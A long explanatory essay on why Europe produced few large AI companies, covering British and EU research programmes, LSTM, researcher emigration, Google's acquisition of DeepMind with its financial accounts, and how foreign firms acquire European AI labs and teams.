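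Japan then chose logic programming as the basis of its Fifth Generation project, a national plan begun in 1982 to build intelligent computers. Warren moved to California, where he co-founded Quintus, a leading seller of Prolog, in 1984. Colmerauer and his colleagues started PrologIA in Marseille the same year. Neither company became large, because businesses lost interest in rule-based AI in the late 1980s.

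The Japanese project alarmed European governments. In Britain a committee under John Alvey, head of research at British Telecom, proposed a national programme in 1982. The government accepted a figure of about £350 million over five years (Hansard, 1983). The committee had wanted the state to pay 90% of the cost of some industrial projects. Ministers refused to pay more than half, fearing that firms would otherwise have too little at stake and the work would lose touch with industry's needs. AI returned as part of the programme under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems", alongside microchips and software engineering.

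The Scientist's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* credited the Alvey programme with getting competing companies and universities to work together, and with luring top scientists back to Britain. It blamed Britain's late start on quarrels between government departments and hostility between academic and industrial researchers. The programme paid half the cost, which suited large electronics companies that could fund the other half but was much less use to a start-up with no revenue.

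Funding also ended just as the results needed to be turned into products. A follow-up committee asked for another $1.5 billion, including $700 million for applications (Stansell, *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project*). The government delayed its answer and never funded a successor on that scale. By the time the official assessment, Guy's *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology*, appeared in 1991, Japan's Fujitsu had bought 80% of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker. Alvey may have strengthened British research, but it had not secured a British-owned computer industry.

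The European Community's ESPRIT programme, launched in 1984, had a similar design and a larger budget. Its first phase cost about 1.5 billion ECU (the accounting unit that preceded the euro), and companies again paid half. Twelve big electronics firms, including Siemens, Philips, Bull and ICL, helped plan it. ESPRIT paid for research that partners from different countries could share, and left each firm to develop its own products. None of the twelve became a major AI company.

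### LSTM and the Lugano group

Some of the most valuable European work of this period was done outside the big programmes. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter, a student at the Technical University of Munich, worked out why neural networks, the kind of model that frontier labs train today, had trouble learning from long sequences. A network that reads a sentence word by word has to learn how an early word affects a later result. During training, the error signal travels back through the steps and is multiplied by some factor at each one. If the factor is 0.9, only about 0.00003 of the signal is left after 100 steps, and the network learns almost nothing from the early words. If it is 1.1, the signal grows about 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable.

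Hochreiter and his supervisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, published a solution in 1997 called long short-term memory, or LSTM. They gave the network memory cells that carry a value forward mostly unchanged. In the version that became standard, the rule is

*c*ₜ = *f*ₜ*c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ*g*ₜ

where *c* is the content of the cell, *g* is new information, and *f* and *i* are "gates" between 0 and 1 that the network learns to control. When *f* is 1, the signal passing back through the cell is multiplied by 1 at every step, so it neither fades nor explodes. The network can hold on to the subject of a sentence until it reaches the verb, and then let go of it.

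Schmidhuber had moved by then to IDSIA, a small institute in Lugano, Switzerland, that an Italian businessman's foundation had set up in 1988. In August 2011 Dan Cireșan and colleagues there won a contest to recognise German traffic signs. Their system got about 99.5% right, against 98.8% for people who took the same test. They had trained it on graphics cards made for video games. A year later, Hinton and two students in Toronto used the same kind of hardware to win the larger ImageNet contest.

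The Toronto team formed a company and soon sold it to Google. IDSIA remained an academic institute. Google later used LSTM in its speech recognition and translation products without needing to buy anything from IDSIA, because the method was public.

### Three careers

Geoffrey Hinton left Britain partly because he needed a job. He had spent his doctorate at Edinburgh on neural networks, which almost everyone there told him were a waste of time. He then taught unpaid for a while at a free school in London before working at Sussex. In an interview for Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning*, he recalled applying to American universities because Britain had no proper faculty jobs. The University of California, San Diego, took him as a postdoctoral researcher. He also remembers the move as liberating, because Britain was so small that it had room for only one approach to AI, while people in San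 Diego were willing to consider his.

Hinton then came back to work at the Applied Psychology Unit in Cambridge. In one project there, he showed Britain's telephone company that a workstation could replace the twenty-foot-high wall that displayed the state of its network, and do the job more cheaply. The managers liked his report but kept the wall because it impressed visiting politicians. In 1982 he joined Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he earned $10,000 less than the next-lowest-paid professor, so money was clearly not the draw. Five years later he moved to Toronto. According to Toronto Life, the Reagan administration's policy in Central America had troubled him.

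Lighthill's report helped to eliminate AI research jobs, but he had approved of research on how the brain works. Most of the people who called neural networks nonsense worked in symbolic AI, the field Lighthill attacked.

Yann LeCun told Mitchell that when he wanted to study neural networks in Paris in the early 1980s, nobody in France was working on machine learning of that kind. He found a professor willing to sign the paperwork, and in 1985 he published, in French, an early method related to backpropagation, the standard way to train networks with many layers. Hinton could read the paper's mathematics, though not its French. They met at a workshop in France that year, and in 1987 LeCun went to Toronto to work with him.

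Bell Labs recruited LeCun in October 1988. He arrived with code for convolutional networks, which look for the same pattern everywhere in an image. Bell Labs gave him a large computer and about 7,000 images of handwritten zip-code digits, and within two months he beat every earlier result on them. Product teams in the company noticed, and by the mid-1990s banks were using the technology to read cheques. LeCun later worked for Facebook and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs.

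Shane Legg moved in the other direction. He grew up and took his first degrees in New Zealand, then went to IDSIA for a doctorate under Marcus Hutter, who was developing a mathematical theory of general intelligence. Legg finished in 2008 and went to London to learn neuroscience at University College's Gatsby unit, where he met Demis Hassabis. They founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010.

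Geoffrey Hinton returned to London for three years from 1998 to set up the Gatsby unit, then went back to Canada, according to his University of Toronto biography. A survey of researcher emigration would count him as a loss to Britain for most of his career. But DeepMind benefited somewhat from those three years, and a good deal from its co-founder Shane Legg, a New Zealander who trained in Switzerland.

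### What the 1963 report on emigration counted

Concern about losing scientists predates all of these careers. In 1963 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, published a report on emigration that popularised the phrase "brain drain", which was already a few years old. According to William Solesbury & Associates' *The Impact of International Mobility on UK Academic Research* (2005), the Society had lost nine of its Fellows in five years, and it wrote to more than 500 heads of university departments. From their answers, it estimated that about 60 university staff left permanently each year, three times as many as a decade earlier, along with 140 people with recent doctorates, or 12% of all new science PhDs.

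Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, pointed out in the Commons that the Society hadn't asked how many scientists were arriving in Britain (Hansard, 1963). He added that about half of the emigrants went to Commonwealth countries, and that a tenth of the Society's Fellows had been born and educated abroad.

When the Society finally counted arrivals as well as departures, in 1987, the loss looked much smaller. Over ten years, 740 academics had left and 556 had arrived, a net loss of about 18 a year across all of British science. By the late 1990s Britain was gaining academics. Bekhradnia and Sastry (2014), in *Migration of Academic Staff to and from the UK*, found about 1.4 arrivals for every departure, and nearly all of the most-cited British researchers who went abroad eventually came back.

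These totals are good evidence against a general collapse of British science, but they reveal very little about AI, where the whole country had perhaps a few dozen active researchers in the 1970s. Hinton was one emigrant among about 74 a year, and he counts the same in the totals as an easily replaced chemist who took a post in Ottawa.

### Which explanations fit the dates?

Emigration is the explanation that best fits the history of neural networks. Hinton and LeCun both left before their work had any commercial value, and by the time it did, North American employers had the people who knew most about it. But emigration doesn't explain why Lugano produced no large company, since the researchers there stayed and won the contests.

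Cuts in public funding explain why Britain had few AI jobs between 1973 and 1983, but not why Sutherland already saw a seven-year lag in 1972, or why France, Germany and Switzerland, which had no Lighthill report, ended up in much the same position. Alvey and ESPRIT later restored funding, but no large AI company followed. Funding cuts and emigration are also hard to treat as competing explanations, because Hinton went abroad when the jobs ran out. William Solesbury & Associates found more broadly that many of the academics who left during the cuts of the 1980s never returned.

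One possible explanation is that Britain had little venture capital. Two MIT engineers founded DEC, the maker of the PDP-10, in 1957 with $70,000 from one of the first American venture capital firms. By 1972, British researchers were asking the state for money to import DEC's computers. Even for recent years, the AI Now Institute finds that British institutions are poorly set up to back such companies, many of which rely on American investors. But venture capital didn't save the American AI start-ups of the 1980s, and it could only make a difference once there was something worth scaling up.

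Small home markets are a weaker explanation, because Europe did produce large home-owned companies in fields close to AI but didn't keep them. Autonomy, founded in Cambridge in 1996, sold customers worldwide software that found patterns in documents, and grew large enough to join the FTSE 100. Hewlett-Packard bought it in 2011 for about $11 billion and wrote off most of that a year later. Lernout & Hauspie, a Belgian speech-recognition company, was worth billions of dollars in 2000, but it collapsed after an accounting fraud and an American firm bought its speech technology.

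Late access to compute mattered at the beginning and end of the period, but much less in between. In the early 1970s, British researchers lacked the computer that everyone else's programs ran on. By 2005, according to the AI Now Institute, Britain ranked third in the world for computing capacity, and it later fell to tenth. In 2011, a small Swiss institute won a contest using graphics cards bought from a shop. A shortage of compute can't have stopped Europeans from founding a neural-network company that year, though it would have made it hard to keep such a company independent as the models grew.

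The dates count most heavily against the idea that a single decision, such as the response to the Lighthill report, deprived Britain of an AI industry. They fit better with the explanation that no European organisation could both pay for neural networks while they were unfashionable and use them once they worked. It is much harder to tell which of such an organisation's resources mattered most. Bell Labs gave LeCun a salary, a computer, data and a product team, so his success there can't show whether Europe was short of capital, customers or compute.

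## What did Britain lose and keep when Google bought DeepMind?

London eventually produced the neural-network company that Lugano and Edinburgh never did. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman founded DeepMind to build general AI, and Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* gives its incorporation date as 23 September 2010. The founders sold it to Google a little over three years later.

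### Investors, compute and rival bids

DeepMind had no product to sell in its first years, so it relied on investors' money, much of it from abroad. Its backers included Peter Thiel's San Francisco firm Founders Fund, Horizons Ventures of Hong Kong, Elon Musk, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype. So foreigners owned part of the company before Google bought it.

In December 2013 DeepMind published a program that learned to play seven Atari video games. It saw only the screen's pixels and the score. It tried moves more or less at random and trained a neural network to predict how many points each move would eventually lead to. The same network design and settings worked for every game. The program beat earlier programs on six of the seven games and a skilled human player on three. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* says DeepMind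 had done nothing of note when Google bought it, which seems harsh.

The method was expensive to extend, because the program needed ten million frames of practice for each Atari game, and a harder problem such as Go would take a bigger network and far more practice. DeepMind also had to compete for staff with Google and Facebook, which had begun to offer very high salaries to the same few people. Hassabis has said that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, told him he could spend his career building a company the size of Google or use the one Page had already built.

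Google competed with two other American bidders, Facebook and Elon Musk, to buy DeepMind. Facebook offered more money, according to a *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis. Hassabis turned Facebook down because Mark Zuckerberg didn't seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Accounts differ on why Musk failed, and he may have helped Google by boasting to Google's Larry Page about his stake in DeepMind.

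Google confirmed the purchase on 26 January 2014 but didn't publish the price, and reports ranged from about $400 million to $650 million. Davies, in *A Lost Decade?*, a chapter in an AI Now Institute report, cites two headlines from that week, one giving "more than $500M" and the other £400 million. At the exchange rate then, about $1.65 to the pound, £400 million was roughly $660 million, close to the $650 million in The Spectator. The $400 million figure may be the British one with the wrong currency sign. Journalists may also have disagreed about whether to count payments that depended on staff staying. Hassabis made $136 million, about a fifth of the price if $650 million is right.

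### The founders' conditions

Besides money, the founders asked that DeepMind stay in London and choose its own research. They also asked that Google not use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes, and that an ethics board oversee how Google used what the lab built. Neither side has published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell which of these were binding terms and which were assurances. The British government wasn't a party to any of these commitments and couldn't enforce them.

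The promise about London has lasted best. DeepMind still has its headquarters there, twelve years on.

The ethics board did worst. Google never named its members, and it reportedly met only once, in 2015, with Musk present. A few months later, Musk helped start OpenAI, a direct competitor.

The military condition lasted longer. In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google adopted company-wide principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new principles. *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026) describes the lab as still trying to contain a staff revolt over defence work in August 2026. Because the founders had sold their shares, they and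 their staff could apply pressure only by threatening to leave.

### Who controlled the lab after 2014

For several years Google mostly left DeepMind alone, but healthcare gave an early sign that Google would make the final decisions. DeepMind and the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, had built Streams, an app that warned staff about patients with kidney problems. Suleyman had promised that patient data would never be connected to Google's accounts or services. In 2018 Google announced that it would take over the Streams team, and hospitals had to decide whether to sign new contracts with Google. Google began shutting the app down in 2021. British patients and hospitals had supplied the data and testing but had no say in whether the app continued.

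DeepMind's founders spent years trying to regain some independence from Google. They proposed a separate legal structure, similar to a non-profit, so that no single company would control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Menna's *DEEPMIND LABS LIMITED*, an entry in a company directory, records a firm of that name registered in August 2019 and since dissolved. It was limited by guarantee, a form without shareholders that British non-profits often use. The firm's date and form fit the founders' plan, but it is a guess that the two were connected.

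Google had understandable reasons to refuse. It had bought the company and then funded seven years of research, and the founders were asking it to keep paying while giving up control of the results. The founders had little leverage other than being able to leave.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google wanted all its AI researchers working on a response. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its Californian research group, and put Hassabis in charge of both, as the London Review of Books' *T for Transformer* recounts. The combined lab, Google DeepMind, released the first Gemini models that December. The merger gave London more influence over Google's products, because a Londoner now ran the work. But the lab had much less freedom to choose projects, since it had to keep Google's main AI product competitive.

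Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026. He became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to the Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who joined DeepMind in 2012, took over its daily operations as a senior vice president. He works at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

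Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that this moved power from London to California. Google disputed that. It pointed out that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and said the lab would keep its research autonomy. Neither source is ideal, since the engineers were anonymous and upset about a reorganisation, and Google's response came from a spokesperson. But both sides agree that the person who runs the lab day to day now works 6,000 miles from its headquarters.

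### A ledger from the company accounts

DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company that Google bought, still files accounts. The table combines its 2024 accounts, from the *Directors' Report and Financial Statements*, with what other sources report about control.

| | Item | Latest figure or position |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in Britain | Staff and related costs | £1,012m (2023: £826m) |
| | Corporation tax charge | £57m (2023: £35m) |
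| | Academic donations and sponsorship | £3.9m (2023: £14.4m) |
| | Spin-outs | Isomorphic Labs, a London drug-discovery company that Alphabet controls |
| Went to Alphabet | Profit after tax | £174m (2023: £113m) |
| | Intellectual property | Alphabet owns it |
| | Direction of research | Head of the lab reports to Google's chief executive |
| | Release of models | Google decides |

The profit figure barely reflects the value of DeepMind's research. All of the company's turnover, £1,325 million in 2024, came from other parts of Alphabet, which pay it for research under a contract that adds a margin to its fees. Turnover exceeded administrative costs by 10% in 2023 and by 19% in 2024, so the profit rose mainly because of the price those other parts of Alphabet paid. Any profit or loss from Gemini appears in Alphabet's accounts in America.

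This arrangement also explains DeepMind's first reported profit. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* reported that turnover rose from £265.5 million in 2019 to £826.2 million in 2020, which turned heavy losses into a £43.8 million profit. DeepMind gave no specific reason for the increase. Since the customer was its own parent, the most likely reason is that Alphabet agreed to pay more.

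The London lab does not appear to have shrunk in 2024. Staff costs rose by £186 million, although turnover fell by £202 million. Other administrative costs fell from about £564 million to £102 million, and the directors attributed the decrease in spending to lower charges from the rest of the group. Alphabet may have stopped charging the British company for computing or some other shared service.

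Payroll is a much larger source of tax than profit. The £57 million corporation tax charge wasn't a cash payment, because about half of it came from using up old losses. At the end of 2024 the tax authority owed the company £90 million in corporation tax, probably in large part because of Britain's tax credit for research spending. The accounts don't give the tax on pay, so it can only be roughly estimated. If £800 million of the staff costs went on salaries of £300,000, plus employer's national insurance, for people in Britain, the state would collect about half of it at that year's rates. That is £400 million, or seven times the corporation tax charge. Some of these people would have had well-paid jobs in London anyway, so the gain to Britain is smaller.

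The number of DeepMind jobs in Britain is harder to find. The company has no staff of its own because other Alphabet companies employ everyone who works for it. Google's main British company had 7,029 employees in 2024, down from 7,422, according to City AM, but that total includes sales staff and engineers outside DeepMind. DeepMind as a whole had about 2,000 people in 2023, some of them in other countries.

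Britain kept some of the benefits of DeepMind's training and spin-outs. DeepMind has paid for university posts and scholarships, though its academic giving fell by almost three-quarters in 2024. Isomorphic Labs brings jobs to London but belongs to the same American group as DeepMind. Hassabis still leads it, according to *DeepMind 重组* (杨, 2026). Suleyman co-founded his next AI company, Inflection, in California, and Arthur Mensch, who had worked for DeepMind in Paris, co-founded Mistral there. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, chose London for his new company, Ineffable Intelligence.

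Britain has also negotiated some access to DeepMind's work. In December 2025 the government and Google DeepMind announced a partnership on science and clean energy (Kahn, 2025, *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*). City AM reported that British scientists would get priority access to some of the lab's technology and that DeepMind would develop a version of Gemini for schools. Google could decline to renew these benefits.

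### The case that Britain lost a national capability

Hardly anyone in British politics objected to the sale in 2014. According to Davies, the government made no formal statement, and DeepMind came up in Parliament only once that year, in a general House of Lords debate on research funding several months after the sale.

The best-known objection to the sale came four years later in *AI Nationalism*, an essay by Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor who went on to chair the government's AI Safety Institute. He argued that AI would affect every part of the economy and that countries would end up competing for talent, compute and data. He therefore saw a leading lab as a strategic resource, like an oil field or an arms factory. He asked whether the government should have blocked the sale, and whether it might still buy DeepMind back and make it independent.

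Davies's figures support part of this. Britain's share of citations among the top 100 recent AI papers was 7.2% with DeepMind and 1.9% without it. By this measure, almost three-quarters of Britain's strength in leading research came from one foreign-owned company. But people who defend the sale can also cite these figures, because the research was done largely in London and Google paid for it.

Davies treats DeepMind as a symbol of both what Britain can attract and its failure to compete without American backing. He also thinks the idea of an AI arms race led ministers to chase a high place in the rankings without a clear plan for what an AI industry should do for the rest of the economy. Keeping DeepMind in British ownership wouldn't have solved that problem.

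Hogarth's idea of buying the lab back has become less practical since 2018. The British company now employs nobody and relies on a written promise of financial support from Google. Its only physical assets at the end of 2024 were furniture and fittings worth £176,000. Hassabis was not one of its two directors. A government that bought its shares would get a famous name and a research contract with Google. It would still have to persuade the researchers to change employers, buy them computers, and negotiate separately for the models.

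### Clegg's defence

Nick Clegg, who was deputy prime minister at the time of the sale, said in April 2026 that he did not regret allowing it (Dunn, 2026, *Nick Clegg is not sorry about the AI revolution*). He respected the founders' decision and thought America had offered them the quickest route to computing power and capital. He was pleased that DeepMind's headquarters stayed in London, because this kept the company's "intellectual capital" in Britain. He said British companies would inevitably look abroad for money and customers, and that people should be proud of them.

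Dunn objected that Alphabet owns the intellectual property. Both points are correct, because the sale transferred control of the lab but left its staff in London. Clegg's argument therefore holds for jobs and skills, but it doesn't address Hogarth's worry about control.

Clegg was more critical of the present situation than his answer about the sale suggests. He told Dunn that Europe's dependence on American technology was incompatible with "basic sovereignty". Yet he also called the push for sovereign AI "dishonest", according to City AM's *UK is of 'marginal relevance'*. He blamed the lack of British foundation models on expensive energy and the government's support for copyright holders. Those problems may well deter companies from training models in Britain today, but they can't explain a sale in 2014, when hardly anybody was training large language models.

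Nick Clegg isn't a neutral judge. He was in the government that let the sale happen, worked for Facebook from 2018 to 2025, and has joined the board of Nscale, which builds data centres. But Hogarth has an interest too, because he invests in technology companies, and the argument that DeepMind needed American money doesn't depend on who makes it.

### Could DeepMind have stayed independent?

Hassabis justified the sale by saying that neither British investors nor venture funds would pay for the compute. Davies confirms that DeepMind cited access to compute as a reason for choosing Google.

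A version of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips. Renting that hardware would have been expensive, but a well-funded start-up could have done it. AlphaZero, which taught itself Go, chess and shogi in 2017, used 5,000 of Google's own AI chips just to generate practice games. Google didn't rent such chips to outsiders until 2018, so an independent DeepMind would have had to wait or use other hardware.

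AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed far less compute. DeepMind trained the 2020 version over a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips. Hassabis and John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for the work. A compute shortage wouldn't have prevented it, but DeepMind might not have managed it without enough money for salaries.

DeepMind's staff cost about £200 million in 2017 and, according to ITPro, £473 million in 2019, which was more than Google paid for the whole company in 2014. In 2019 Google also wrote off about £1.1 billion it had lent to DeepMind and paid the lab £265.5 million for that year's research. An independent DeepMind doing the same work would have needed at least £1.4 billion in outside funding by the end of 2019. It might have needed less if it had hired fewer people or sold products, but either change would have made it a different kind of lab.

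The British government was planning on a much smaller scale. Two months after the sale, it announced £42 million over five years for a new national institute for data science, named after Alan Turing. It could have afforded more. The Alvey programme of the 1980s cost £350 million, or around £1 billion in 2014 prices, although industry paid part of that and ministers spread the rest over many projects. In 2014 they would have had to give a similar sum to one company with fewer than a hundred staff and no revenue, during an austerity programme. A government willing to do that would probably have backed several other companies too, and lost most of the money.

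OpenAI is a better test of whether private investors would fund an independent lab, because its backers included Musk and Thiel, both early investors in DeepMind. It started in December 2015 with pledges of $1 billion but eventually collected only about $130 million in donations. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, which also became its supplier of computing. Rich Americans who wouldn't fund an independent lab in San Francisco for more than a few years were unlikely to fund one in London.

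But OpenAI's example also weakens the case for selling. Microsoft bought a share of the profits and a close commercial relationship, and OpenAI kept its own board and management. DeepMind might have made a similar deal if it had stayed independent until 2018 or 2019. That would have taken a few hundred million pounds, which a determined government and a group of investors could have raised together. Hassabis was probably right that nobody would pay for what DeepMind became, but it is much less certain that nobody could have funded it until better offers came along.

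Even then, the lab would have depended on an American company for its chips. Britain would have had more say over the lab's ownership and perhaps its research, and a much larger share of any rise in its value. Blocking the sale without offering money would have achieved none of this, because the founders could have closed the company and taken jobs at Google.

### The researchers who left in 2026

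Despite Google's money, several well-known researchers left DeepMind's London office for Anthropic during 2026. Nolan names John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had all worked on AlphaFold. Reed (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis Takes Chair Role as Google Deepmind Reshuffles* that Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, announced his departure on the day Hassabis stepped aside and is starting a new venture.

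Dean's exit matters far more to Google than to Britain, because he had built his career at Google in California. Jumper, Adler and Pritzel moved from one American-owned company to another, so Britain's share of ownership didn't change. Anthropic has an office in London, so Britain may have kept their taxes and expertise.

Staff gave Nolan several reasons for the low morale. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, and three engineers said the company had neglected AI coding. Others disliked the defence contracts or the loss of DeepMind's separate identity. Most of these complaints concern decisions Google made as owner, so the sale may have contributed to the departures twelve years later. But researchers were leaving other labs in 2026 too, and an independent DeepMind would have had to compete with the same offers from Anthropic.

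The departures had no obvious effect on Google's models by the end of the year. According to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026), four new versions of Gemini had restored the company's standing by November. People who have since left may have worked on those versions, so it is too early to judge the damage. Kavukcuoglu credits part of the recent progress to AI models that help build their successors. If he is right, the lab may come to depend less on any particular researcher in London and more on computing power, which Alphabet owns. Alphabet expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026.

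## How do foreign firms obtain a lab or a team, and what do they get?

Google acquired DeepMind by buying all its shares. It could instead have licensed DeepMind's Atari-playing program and hired the founders, or opened its own lab in London and recruited DeepMind's staff one at a time. Foreign firms have used all three methods, and what remains in the lab's home country differs with each.

| | Full acquisition | Acquihire | Licence-and-hire deal | Branch office |
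|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Buyer gets them | Buyer gets them | Existing owners keep them | Nobody sells any |
| Patents, code and model weights | Buyer owns them | Buyer owns them but may not need them | Buyer can use them; the start-up still owns them | Previous employer keeps them |
| Data | Buyer gets it, within privacy law and existing contracts | Buyer gets whatever there is | Only what the licence covers | Previous employer keeps it |
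| Staff | Keep their contracts under a new owner | Buyer takes the people it wants | Leading staff resign and join the buyer | Individuals resign and join the branch |
| What can stay in the home country | The workplace | The published research | The company, its name and its products | The jobs |

### Full acquisition: AMD and Silo AI

A full acquisition usually begins with a confidential offer. The buyer inspects the company's accounts, checks that employees have signed over their inventions, and looks for debts and lawsuits it would inherit. The two sides sign an agreement and wait for any government approvals, and then the buyer pays for the shares. The employees don't have to do anything, since they still work for the same company.

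Silo AI, in Helsinki, built AI systems for large companies such as Allianz, Philips, Rolls-Royce and Unilever, and trained open language models. AMD, an American chipmaker that competes with Nvidia, bought it because it wanted more people who could get AI models running well on its hardware. AMD (2024) put the price at about $665 million in cash. AMD signed the agreement on 10 July 2024 and completed the purchase on 12 August. Peter Sarlin, Silo AI's co-founder and chief executive, stayed to lead the team and reported to an AMD senior vice president.

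AMD got Silo AI's code, customer contracts and roughly 300 staff. The workplace stayed in Finland, and anyone could still use the open models Silo AI had already released. Nine months after the sale, the state funding agency Business Finland (2025) awarded AMD Silo AI €15 million to lead a five-year research programme with Finnish companies and universities. The grant pays for work in Finland, but AMD still owns the lab and can decide its future.

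Buying a whole company also gives governments a transaction to examine, as Meta discovered when it bought Manus, an AI-agent company with Chinese founders.

### Acquihire: the auction of DNNresearch

After Geoffrey Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever won the ImageNet contest in 2012, several companies wanted to hire them. Hinton thought a big firm would pay far more to buy a company than to employ three academics, so the three founded DNNresearch, which had no products and no other staff. A Toronto lawyer told Hinton he could hire a negotiator or hold an auction, and he chose the auction.

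Hinton ran the auction in December 2012 from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe, during the conference now called NeurIPS. The bidders were Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and China's Baidu. Bidding began at $12 million and rose by at least $1 million at a time, according to Coinlive's *2012 180 days that changed the destiny of mankind*. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million because he preferred Google to Baidu, the other remaining bidder. Google completed the purchase in March 2013. BestHub's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton* gives the same price and cites Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*.

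That was almost $15 million per person, compared with about $2.2 million for each Silo AI employee. Google must have been paying mainly for the three researchers' future work and to keep them away from Baidu and Microsoft, because the team had already published its method. Canada lost less than the sale of the whole company suggests. Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved to California, but Hinton worked for Google part-time and kept his post at the University of Toronto.

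The DeepMind sale was also largely a talent acquisition, according to a Re/code report quoted in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014).

### Licence-and-hire: Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection, which Mustafa Suleyman co-founded after leaving DeepMind, trained its own models and ran a chatbot called Pi. On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of the staff, about 70 people according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024), but it did not buy the company.

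The main source for how the deal worked is a decision by Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, or CMA. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Microsoft did five things:

1. It made job offers to individual employees. Some turned them down.
2. It bought a licence to use Inflection's intellectual property. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could still sell the same rights to others.
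3. It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
4. It increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on how the company could spend it.
5. It agreed to lend some of its new employees back to Inflection for a while, as technical support.

The CMA removed the prices from the published decision, but Fast Company's *Microsoft's Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion* reported that Microsoft paid $620 million for the licence and $33 million for the waiver. An insider put the total above $1 billion, including pay. Investors in Inflection's first funding round would get back $1.50 for every dollar invested, and those in the second round $1.10.

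These figures are hard to reconcile. The second round had raised $1.3 billion, according to Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech*. Repaying 1.1 times that would take $1.43 billion, more than twice what Microsoft paid Inflection. Perhaps Microsoft, itself an investor, didn't expect repayment, or some of the $1.3 billion may have been computing rather than cash.

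Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. Inflection kept its chatbot, users, trademark and models. But the CMA thought that AI intellectual property soon loses value unless a skilled team keeps developing it, which is partly why it treated the deal as a merger. Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses, and five months later announced a limit on free users' messages to Pi.

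It's less clear what Microsoft gained. In June 2026, Microsoft AI, the division Suleyman had come to run, described its own reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft AI, 2026). The model scored 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, and was competitive with Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range Anthropic model, on many benchmarks. The result is respectable, but it came more than two years after the deal, and Microsoft had hired many other researchers in between.

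In 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a minority stake in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin et al., 2026) describes the investment as a way to recruit Wang and the best people from Scale's safety and evaluation lab.

Employees who don't get an offer can do badly in these deals. In *The Rise of Reverse Acquihires*, the venture capital firm Founder Collective counted about 150 people left behind at restructured companies and warned that staff shares may pay nothing even when a deal looks like a success.

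### Branch office: three employers in Zurich

A firm can also open an office where researchers already live. It registers a local subsidiary, hires a few well-known people and relies on them to attract others. The office can use computers anywhere in the world, so it needs little equipment of its own.

Zurich has a leading technical university, ETH, and foreign firms have long had offices there. Google started its machine-learning research team in the city in June 2016, according to the company's *Zurich calling*. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai later worked together for Google in Zurich and helped create the Vision Transformer, which processes images with the type of neural network used in language models. None of the three did his doctorate in Switzerland.

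Beyer and two other researchers left Google DeepMind in late 2024 to start OpenAI's Zurich office (heise online, *OpenAI opens office in Switzerland*). By June 2025 they had left for Meta, and OpenAI confirmed their departure (OODA Loop, *Meta Poaches Three OpenAI Researchers*). In a post, Beyer said he would remain in Zurich and denied getting a $100 million signing bonus (quoted in The Decoder, *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team*, 2025).

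The team worked for three American companies in less than a year. Switzerland's share of researchers by place of work didn't change, and its share by ownership of the employer didn't either, since no Swiss company had employed them. OpenAI and Meta got the team's skills and its habit of working together, but no rights to anything it had built for Google.

OpenAI's Zurich office stayed open after its founding team left. In mid-2026 the region's promotion agency, Greater Zurich Area, still listed OpenAI among the companies with research operations there, alongside Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of them American. Swiss start-ups have to compete with these companies' salaries to hire good researchers, but they may also be able to recruit people who first came to Zurich to work for them.

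Companies also hire individuals without opening an office or buying a company. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, created OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became very popular in early 2026. He joined OpenAI that February, and the project passed to an independent foundation. Austria lost a potential founder of a large company, but its programmers can still use and modify his code.

### Other sales of British, European and Canadian firms

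Most of the prices below come from press reports at the time.

| Company | Year announced | Buyer | Price | What became of the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
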